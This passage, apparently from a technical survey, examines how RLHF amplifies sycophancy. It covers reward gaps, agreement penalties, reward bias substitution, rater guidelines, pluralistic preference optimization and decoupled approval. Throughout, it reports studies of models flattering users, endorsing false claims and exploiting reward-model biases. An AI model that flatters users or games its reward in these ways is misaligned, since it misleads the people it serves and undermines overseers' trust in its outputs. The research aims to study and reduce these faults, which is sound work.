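The average gap can also be misleading when optimization is strong, because the weights grow exponentially and a few very high scores can outweigh everything else. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Corrections then score 0.7 points higher on average. Starting from 40%, agreement falls to 35% at $\beta = 0.5$, as the mean-gap condition predicts, but rises to 79% at $\beta = 2$, because the policy now mostly gives the few flattering answers that score 3. A developer who tested only a lightly trained model would conclude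 that this reward was safe.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap in reward between agreeing and correcting replies can shift only when a rater compares one of each, and most comparisons are not mixed in this way. When both replies praise the proof, the reward model learns which kind of praise is better, and when both correct it, the model learns which correction is better.

Shapira and colleagues summarize the raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds that the agreeing answer $y_1$ beats the correcting answer $y_0$:

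$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two rewards. If that model describes the raters correctly and there is enough data, $B(x)$ equals the mean gap $\Delta$. Raters who prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of mixed pairs produce a gap of $\log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$, rounded to 0.5 in the worked example.

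Raters who prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time can produce a model that agrees even more often. If the model started with agreement and correction equally likely, training at $\beta = 1$ would bring its rate of agreement to 62%, and any stronger training would raise it further.

The overall win rate is not enough to find the gap, however, because log-odds give extra weight to answers that almost always lose. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 20% are absurd and win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56% of mixed pairs, yet their average log-odds are −0.10, so light training would reduce agreement. A developer who has only the overall win rate could wrongly expect agreement to increase.

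Real raters may also make choices that no single set of scores can reproduce. The gap is then at least the bias minus an allowance for the reward model's error. If the true and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the allowance is $0.02/(0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.22$. A bias of 0.5 would still guarantee a gap of at least 0.28, but a bias of 0.2 would not guarantee any gap.

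The bias favours whatever the user has said, whichever side of an issue that is. Raters can prefer responses that agree with the user, whether the user thinks a policy works or fails. Balancing a dataset between the two views therefore does not remove the bias.

Studies of real preference data have found that raters tend to favour answers that match the user's beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why. Raters may prefer a supportive reply even when they don't share the user's view, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and reward the answer that agrees with it. If the second reason is right, feedback may favour sycophancy more when people rate answers to their own prompts, as they do on Chatbot Arena, than when strangers rate them. The person who wrote a prompt is more likely than a stranger to hold the mistaken belief behind it, and so to mark down a reply that corrects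 it.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A direct test would have each prompt's writer and an independent rater judge the same mixed pairs, then compare the two values of $B$. Independent raters would not remove the bias entirely, because they too can share a popular misconception or like a kind reply.

The diagnosis also differs, since the evidence points to a fault in the objective if the rater shares the student's mistake, and to a fault in the feedback channel if a warm reply wins the rater over. Both faults can produce a 62% preference and the same reward gap, so a developer can't tell which one is present by measuring the reward model.

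### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. Some prompts suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and others challenged the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

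On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The rate was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. On most prompts, the correcting answers scored higher, and light training to raise these scores should make a model less sycophantic there. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised some sycophancy scores and lowered others.

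The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The instruction to support the user also changes an answer's style, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so part of the tilt may come from a preference for encouraging prose. Some prompts have no false claim to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also much smaller than many that companies use.

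The researchers then checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour, using best-of-N sampling. This method involves no training: the model writes $N$ answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The change in agreement is again a covariance,

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\ U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters here. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, even by a hair, a model that agrees 40% of the time would produce an agreeing answer as its best of four with probability $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%.

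As predicted, agreement rose with $N$ on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt. Some match was likely, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and pick the answers. But they measured the tilt on answers that one model wrote to specification, and it still predicted what happened when a different model answered normally. They also found that this second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, though one before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about training in general.

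### The penalty that cancels the growth

Since the trouble comes from extra reward for agreement, the developer can subtract it. Let the corrected reward be $r - \lambda A$ on prompts where the user is wrong. The average weight of agreeing answers falls from $m_1$ to $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda}$, while the weight of corrections stays at $m_0$. Agreement stays at its starting rate when the two are equal, so

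$$m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is below $m_0$, no penalty is needed. In the worked example, $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.5\beta}$, so the penalty is 0.5 at every optimization strength. When scores vary within each group, the right penalty can change with $\beta$. In the earlier case with a few very high scores, the right penalty is zero at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.86 at $\beta = 2$.

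The table gives the agreement rate in the worked example, starting from 40%, for the right penalty and for two wrong ones.

| Optimization strength $\beta$ | No penalty | Penalty 0.3 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| 4 | 83% | 60% | 40% | 23% |
| 8 | 97% | 77% | 40% | 12% |

Training magnifies an error in the penalty just as it magnifies the original bias. The argument for a penalty of 0.5 is that it changes the model least, even though the last column might look better because it shows less praise for a student who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more than the starting model, the one this penalty produces is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It moves probability from agreeing answers to corrections but preserves the relative odds within each group, so the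 model keeps whatever RLHF taught it about writing a clear correction.

The penalty only returns the tutor to where it started, praising the bad proof 40% of the time. If the model learned to flatter from its example answers, as many of the models in the previous section's experiments did, the penalty leaves that habit in place. It works equally well for a faulty objective and a faulty channel, because it acts on the reward rather than the raters. But the ratings stay as biased as before and will bias the next reward model too.

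A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts where the user is wrong. It holds the average agreement rate at its starting level, so agreement can rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not train a model with either version.

In practice, the hard part is computing $A$. The developer needs a detector for whether an answer endorses the user's view, which might be another language model acting as judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The penalty must also apply only when the user is wrong, or the tutor will learn to dispute valid proofs. A system that could recognise every false claim would nearly solve the original problem, so a realistic version would use training prompts with known errors, in the hope that what the model learns generalises to other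 prompts.

Agreement is often indirect, too. A reply can avoid the word "correct" and still leave the student believing in the proof. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers, or 8% of all the starting model's answers. With the 0.5 penalty and $\beta = 4$, agreement rises to 60% instead of staying at 40%, and undetected agreement grows from 8% of all answers to 39%. The detector would then catch only about a third of agreeing answers, down from 80% before training.

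Papadatos and Freedman had already tested such a penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then asked for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like the poem, claiming to dislike it or giving no opinion, and measured how much the user's opinion changed the tone of the feedback. With best-of-N sampling up to $N = 32$, the plain reward made the feedback more sycophantic and the penalized reward made it less sycophantic. They did not train a model against the new reward, which would have put more optimization pressure on the probe, and they warn that probes can be brittle. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals.

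### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Even a perfect detector would not be enough, because a reward model usually has several biases. If a developer removes one, training still rewards the policy for raising its score, so the policy may exploit the remaining biases more. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this reward bias substitution and study it in a paper of the same name.

Their main experiment penalized length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a public reward model after subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, so the harshest version took 16 points from a 200-token answer. They repeated each setting with four random seeds. As the penalty increased:

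| Measure | No penalty | Harshest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and the rate at which the model gave in to users did not change significantly. Without the penalty, RLHF left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues explain this by noting that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to favour confident answers, so a model trained to be brief drops the hedges first.

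This is convincing evidence that a penalty can work as intended and still make the model worse. It is less clear that all the harm came from the model substituting confidence for length. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning before stating a fact, which could lower trivia accuracy even if the model had no tendency to sound sure. The rise in confidence fits substitution better. The experiment penalized length rather than agreement, and nobody has yet shown the same effect for the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose.

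That penalty may also have side effects, because answers that agree with the user tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other users had judged the author to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the author were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. When the researchers asked for a bare verdict instead, they found no reliable relationship. If the same difference held in the worked example, cutting agreement from 83% to 40% would make the average answer about 54 characters longer, because corrections take more explaining. The extra length would be harmless in itself, but a developer who then penalized length would push the model back towards agreement.

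Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by how the trained model's true reward changes and whether any bias other than the targeted one shifts.

| True reward | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They put the length experiment in the bottom right cell. A correction's cell can also depend on the data used to build it, since human raters and AI judges may connect length with quality differently.

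### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, checking for example that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But the correction's benefit or harm appears in the new answers that the policy produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the fixed answers can distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

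The proof uses an invented case in which each answer has three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the original reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the test set, the three numbers are unrelated to one another.

Now apply the same correction to four different starting models. Their answers follow a bell curve and differ only in how length goes together with the other two qualities. In this setting, training raises the average of each quality in proportion to its covariance with the reward. Removing length therefore changes average confidence by $-\beta$ times its correlation with length, and average quality by $-\beta$ times its own. The results at $\beta = 1$ are:

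| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Model D's longer answers were its better ones, so a reward for length had been improving quality by accident, and the correction removed that benefit. No statistic computed from the test set can reveal this, because the answers, their true quality, the old scores and the new scores are identical in all four cases. Adding more test answers of the same kind would not help.

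Lamparth and colleagues use "substitution" for any shift in another bias, up or down, which is broader than the everyday idea of one bias replacing another. It therefore includes model C, whose confidence falls. The proof doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. If the correlation between length and confidence in C were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the test set would still look the same.

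The one exception is that a developer who knows $\beta$ can use the weights $e^{\beta r}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do, if the test answers come from the starting model itself. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, which is also when the developer most needs a warning.

Ranking tests also miss changes in the spread of the rewards, which corrections often cause as a side effect. For example, doubling every reward leaves the order of the answers unchanged but affects training just as doubling $\beta$ would. In the worked example without a penalty, that would raise agreement from 83% to 97%.

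Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published length correction on five reward models. The correction estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts that trend. Across all answers to a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy has to choose among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher after the correction, and using one of them to pick the best of several answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The correction did improve results for two reward models on the general instructions.

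### What a developer should check

The same researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve showed that the trained policy improved but did not measure a stated set of other biases. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although a length penalty is likely to affect it. Several of the corrections may well have worked, but the published results can't rule out other outcomes.

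The remedy is to examine what the optimized policy produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the outcomes can be told apart if the developer measures true reward and the other biases in the policy's answers before and after the correction. The result follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, but it turns into a practical set of checks. For an agreement penalty on the tutoring assistant, they would look like this:

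- Optimize once with the original reward and once with the penalized one, using best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and have trusted raters compare the two sets of answers. The judge should not share the reward model's standards, or it will repeat its mistakes.
- Measure length, stated confidence and sycophancy in both sets. For a tutor, it also makes sense to count how often the model rejects valid proofs.
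- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the penalty, so that a change in optimization pressure doesn't pass for an effect of the penalty itself.
- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another.
- Rebuild the detector with labels from a different group of raters, or from people instead of an AI judge, and see whether the outcome changes.

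If the answers get worse, the developer should try a range of weaker penalties. If quality falls with the full penalty of 0.5 but rises with a penalty of 0.25, the first penalty was too strong. If every weaker penalty also lowers quality, the detector is probably penalizing something useful along with the flattery, such as clear confirmation of the steps the student got right, and the developer needs a better detector.

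These checks take more work than running a benchmark, mainly because they need trusted judgements of new answers. They also cover only the biases on the developer's list. A tutor that stops praising bad proofs might start to steer students away from hard questions, and a developer who measured only length, confidence and agreement would not notice.

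## Better preference data and rater guidelines

A penalty leaves the ratings as biased as before, so a developer whose objective is at fault will eventually need better ratings. Collecting them means choosing who rates, what instructions they follow, how long they have, what reference material they can consult, and which prompts and answers they compare. Researchers know a good deal about what existing ratings reward but have much less evidence about which changes would improve them, and most of that evidence comes from language models acting as raters.

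### What existing ratings reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked whether human raters prefer flattery. They used a language model as a grader, which first judges the user's claim so that it can separate warranted from inappropriate agreement. It also scores each reply on a seven-point scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The grader can detect silent agreement too, as when an assistant drafts a document that exaggerates the user's qualifications without comment.

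Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a reply that most of the researchers had accepted. The grader's absolute flag rates are therefore probably too high, but comparisons between groups of replies should be more reliable.

The team applied the grader to about 42,000 examples from three human preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, published by Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on replies to their own prompts. Community Alignment, designed to study diverse values, has annotators from five countries. Each gap below, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable (or the only one flagged) minus the share in which the other reply was.

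| Measure | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both replies equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap in agreeableness, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

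Raters preferred agreeable replies, but often when agreeing was correct. They also tended to reject replies that disputed valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they like being agreed with.

But the small gaps in inappropriate agreement can be misleading. In about 85% of HH-RLHF comparisons, the grader gave both replies the same verdict, so those pairs could not show a preference. When it flagged only one reply, raters chose that reply 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is not far below the 62% used in the previous section's worked example, a bias that hard optimization can turn into a serious problem. Given how the grader tends to judge, some of the flagged replies were probably fine, and raters may have been right to choose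 them.

### How far this conflicts with earlier evidence

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had put more of the blame on human judgement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the same HH-RLHF data and had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from those features. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and raters also favoured truthfulness.

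On ordinary replies, both studies find a modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF. The interpretations differ because Sharma and colleagues did not separate cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. Their analysis held GPT-4's truthfulness label fixed, which partly addresses the problem, but the later study split cases by whether the user's claim was valid, which is a better test of whether raters reward flattery.

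The 2023 paper also describes an experiment with no equivalent in the Meta study. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write persuasive replies agreeing with each one, and used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 candidates. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This is probably partly a preference for detail, since the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

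People showed a similar weakness. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had trouble telling which reply was true, and were not defending their own views, because they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

The two results are consistent if raters judge models' ordinary replies reasonably well but judge replies selected to persuade badly. Training moves a model's replies from the first kind towards the second, so an audit of old ratings can understate how often raters will misjudge the trained model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test for this, because they did not train a model on the preference labels they audited. The developer should repeat the audit on replies from the trained model.

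### Who rates, and what they compare

The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits the previous section's conjecture that people mark down corrections of their own beliefs, since Arena voters were judging replies to prompts they had written. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the replies and in what the annotators thought their job was. American annotators in Community Alignment favoured the more agreeable reply to false factual claims by 10.1 points, though that figure comes from only 375 comparisons. Hiring a more diverse panel is worth trying, but this comparison doesn't justify expecting a 25-point improvement from it.

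Users' preference for agreeable replies also depends on whether they welcome criticism. In Chatbot Arena, users who made valid claims preferred the more agreeable reply by 21.8 points when they signalled that they wanted validation and by 13.4 when they invited criticism. Users who made a false claim but welcomed criticism preferred the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points. A developer who wants ratings that favour correction could collect more prompts of this last kind, but will also need prompts from defensive users, because they will use the assistant too.

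Balance matters even when the raters are good. Suppose they choose correctly in 90% of pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting reply, and users are right in 90% of the prompts. The agreeing reply then wins

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of the pairs. A reward model that cannot tell true claims from false ones would learn to score agreement about 1.5 points higher everywhere, since $\log(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.5$. The raters have made few mistakes, and the reward still has a large tilt. If users are right in half the prompts, the figure falls to 50% and the shortcut stops paying.

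Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing the data this way, by whether the claim is valid, how open the user is and what the subject is. For the tutoring assistant, the developer could pair each faulty proof with a sound one of similar length and difficulty, and show raters two replies to each proof, one that praises it and one that corrects it. Using only faulty proofs would reward the model for disputing every proof.

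### What raters are told

Anthropic is one of the few companies that publish a broad specification of how their models should behave. Its constitution for Claude explicitly discourages sycophancy. However, when Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution into a reward in *From Constitutions to Control*, they found that a written principle doesn't guarantee that raters will apply it.

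They used a Claude model to break the document into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Three open models then ranked candidate replies with the constitution as their guide. The researchers fitted a reward of the form

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

where $s_k$ is a reply's score on criterion $k$ and the weight $w_k$ shows how much the rankings favoured it. The weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS 20B, close to zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B, so Gemma had rewarded sycophancy while following a document that discourages it.

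Because the weights were separate, the researchers could see the fault and correct it. They made the sycophancy weight increasingly negative, picked the best candidate replies under the new reward and trained each model to imitate them. They then had the models rate the same text after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models, including on types of text absent from the training data. This is better evidence for a penalty than the studies in the previous section offered, because the researchers trained models with the penalty. However, they chose the training replies from a fixed pool, so the models had little opportunity to find ways around the grader.

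Their way of scoring sycophancy is also useful because it can detect a change of verdict without needing the correct answer. The grader compares a reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The method would miss a tutor that praises every proof regardless of what the student thinks of it.

Human raters for some well-known datasets received much less detailed instructions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to imagine themselves as the person asking, which may have encouraged them to prefer answers that agreed with them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that raters who share the same values can interpret a word like "helpful" differently. It recommends concrete examples and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and notes that forcing an unsure rater to choose hides the uncertainty.

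Several research teams have written instructions closer to what a developer needs. *Beacon* (2025), a test of sycophancy, required annotators to reward evidence-based reasoning above polish or tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, required paid raters to justify their evaluations in detail, although its tasks took only three or four minutes. Written reasons let a developer see whether a rater found the error or just liked the reply.

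Raters can apply a definition of sycophancy with fair consistency. In a small pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators judged 48 interactions against a written rubric. They decided whether the user had given a cue, whether the reply had shifted towards it, and whether the shift had made the reply worse. Pairs of annotators gave the same final classification 86.1% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed least about whether there had been a cue (alpha 0.46). Two of the three had helped write the paper, so hired raters would probably agree less.

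### How instructions to automated judges change a model

Researchers can change an automated judge's instructions and hold everything else fixed, which makes the effect of wording easier to measure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 pleasant-sounding values, such as empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each one. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, yet many of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

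The team also wrote an opposite rubric for each value, one that favoured accuracy and candour. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps, with a language model scoring the replies by one rubric or the other. Training with the original rubrics led to inappropriate agreement on 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference had been 0.34 points at step 10 and 1.66 at step 500, so it was still growing when training ended. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

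The researchers chose values that were likely to reward flattery, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often ordinary rubrics do so. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows that a guideline can cause a fault in the objective without anyone intending it. A developer should therefore check every rubric for phrases like "validate their views" before using it.

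It also suggests, discouragingly, that changing the rubric may do little to repair the problem. Rubrics that explicitly rewarded correction lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point from the 37.89% rate under a neutral judge. The effect might be stronger with a larger model or longer training. Sharma and colleagues had more success when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. The replies it then selected were consistently less sycophantic than those it selected without the request.

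### A sample guideline

Under a hypothetical guideline for the tutoring assistant, raters assess the student's claim before reading any reply and score correctness separately from tone.

1. Before opening the replies, decide whether the student's main claim is right and write one sentence explaining why. If you can't tell, choose "cannot judge" and pass the item to a specialist. You will be paid the same.
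2. Score correctness from 0 to 3. Give 0 for endorsing a false claim or disputing a true one, 1 for avoiding the question, 2 for the right verdict without a useful reason, and 3 for the right verdict with a reason the student can check.
3. Score specific credit as 0 or 1. Give 1 if the reply identifies something the student actually did right. General praise, such as "excellent work", earns nothing.
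4. Score manner as 0 or 1. Give 1 if the reply is clear and respectful.
5. Prefer the reply with the higher correctness score, and use the other scores only to break ties. Give no credit for length or a confident tone.

The student who tested $n^2 + n + 41$ for ten values could get either of two replies. The first calls the proof excellent, notes that all ten results are prime, and describes the argument as a complete verification by cases. The second confirms that the ten calculations are right, explains that ten cases can't prove a claim about every $n$, and points out that $n = 40$ gives $40 \times 41 + 41 = 41 \times 41$.

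| Score | Praising reply | Correcting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0–3) | 0 | 3 |
| Specific credit (0–1) | 1 | 1 |
| Manner (0–1) | 1 | 1 |
| Preferred | No | Yes |

The guideline does not add up the scores because the praising reply earns full marks for credit and manner. A simple total would give it 2 points, the same as a curt, discouraging reply that gives only the right verdict. Under the guideline, the curt reply ranks above the praising reply and below the full correction, so the reward model still learns to give kindness some weight.

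If the student's proof were sound, a reply that invented a gap in it would score 0 for correctness. This protects against training a tutor to be contrary. The first step also lets the rater form an independent opinion before reading a persuasive reply. The rater can still abandon that opinion, so the step does not fully fix a channel failure.

### Making labels where no right answer exists

Such a guideline is little use for someone asking whether to skip a sister's wedding, because the rater has no correct verdict to write down. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, propose asking whether the other people affected could accept the advice. Their method needs no human labels. For each prompt:

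1. A frozen copy of the model lists people with a stake in the situation and keeps the three most relevant. For a researcher who wants AI to write conference reviews, it chose the papers' authors, the official overseeing the reviews and the researcher's partner.
2. The model being trained writes ten replies. Some answer the prompt directly, some take a stakeholder's viewpoint, and some respond to a version of the story told from another person's perspective. The variety matters because a model that nearly always sides with the user would otherwise produce no alternative to reward.
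3. The frozen copy decides whether each reply endorses the user or pushes back. It then plays the three stakeholders and the user in turn, and each accepts or vetoes the reply.
4. A reply that everyone accepts becomes the preferred one in a pair with a reply that anyone vetoes. The model trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO that also directly raises the probability of the preferred reply.

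The researchers use vetoes rather than votes so that a majority can't override one person's serious objection. They repeated the process three times in their main experiments and tested it on four kinds of prompt, with a separately trained model for each. The averages across four model families were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human rate of endorsing the user, on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
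| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sides with someone whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both parties when each tells their side of the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

A model could do well on the last three tests just by criticizing everyone, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked for this. The trained Qwen3-8B model was more likely than the untrained one to blame someone whom Reddit users had cleared, although it had the best overall balance of errors among the methods tested. It blamed both parties to the same conflict about as often as it cleared both.

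The results on general advice need more caution. The endorsement rate counts only replies that explicitly take a side, which the untrained Qwen3-8B did in just 115 of 1,000 cases. Its rate was 82.6%, compared with 49.6% for people. Training lowered it to about 49%, but the researchers had tuned their settings on other prompts of the same kind until the model came close to the human rate. In that tuning, the rate was about 80% without the extra term that raises the preferred reply's probability, 57% at the chosen strength and 33% at a higher one. The rate also fell with each round of training. The method reduces endorsement, but researchers still have to choose how far to reduce it.

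The simulated stakeholders appear to contribute. When the researchers had the model choose between replies without them, endorsement rose to 88.9%. A prompt telling the untrained model to consider the people affected lowered endorsement only to 68.1%. The method can also fail completely. With settings designed for Qwen, the stakeholders simulated by Llama 3.1 8B vetoed every reply, which left nothing to train on. Because the model simulates the stakeholders, they may also reflect its own stereotypes about what a mother or an employer would want.

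Training a model to stay neutral was a poor alternative. When people described harmful plans, the model almost never explicitly took a side, but it still validated their feelings and accepted their account of events. When one user admitted to cheating on a partner, it reassured them that everyone goes through tough times.

### What better ratings cannot reach

Some flattery arises after training, from information the assistant receives about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

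Changing the ratings cannot remove this cause, because the profile enters the prompt at deployment. A rater who sees only the bare question would never observe the effect. The more direct repair is to withhold the profile when the user wants something checked, so the tutor would assess the proof without first reading that the student is proud of their mathematics. Sensitivity varies widely across models, which suggests that training influences it, but the study did not investigate which part of training matters. The study also used invented profiles that state people's views more plainly than real data would, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

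The more serious limit is that a guideline cannot help a rater who cannot see the error. Suppose a conscientious rater who knows little mathematics follows the sample guideline and tests the student's formula for $n = 11$ to $30$. All twenty values are prime, as are those up to $n = 39$. The rater becomes more confident that the student is right and scores the praise above the correction, despite having followed every instruction. The "cannot judge" option doesn't help, because the rater has no idea that anything is wrong.

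More time would not necessarily help either if raters spent it on further calculations, and long sessions may also affect their judgment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that strain from sustained work may change what raters reward, whether or not a reply agrees with the user. A developer can check for this by giving a rater some of the same items early and late in a session.

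Reference material addresses the problem more directly. A worked solution that mentions $n = 40$ would let almost any rater recognise the better reply. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows roughly how much a fully informed judge could help. They had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic replies to each misconception and used different judges to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a reply that failed to correct the user about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth did so about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 replies contained a correction.

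The developer can find out which investment is worthwhile by mixing proofs with known errors into the raters' ordinary work and varying how hard the errors are to spot. If raters miss easy errors, or notice them and reward the praise anyway, the instructions need improving. If they catch the easy errors but miss the hard ones, the developer should spend the money on worked solutions and specialists.

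## Decoupled approval: scoring one action while taking another

Worked solutions and specialists help when raters can't find an error on their own. They help less when the fault is in the feedback channel, as with the mathematician who was won over by the tutor's textbook tone.

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed decoupled approval as a remedy for such failures. It collects a score for one action while the system takes another, which makes it harder for an action to inflate its own score. They proved that this removes the incentive to tamper if tampering changes every score by the same amount, and the method worked well in a simulated world. Persuasive answers break that condition, so the proof doesn't apply to the mathematician's case.

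### Approval and corrupted scores

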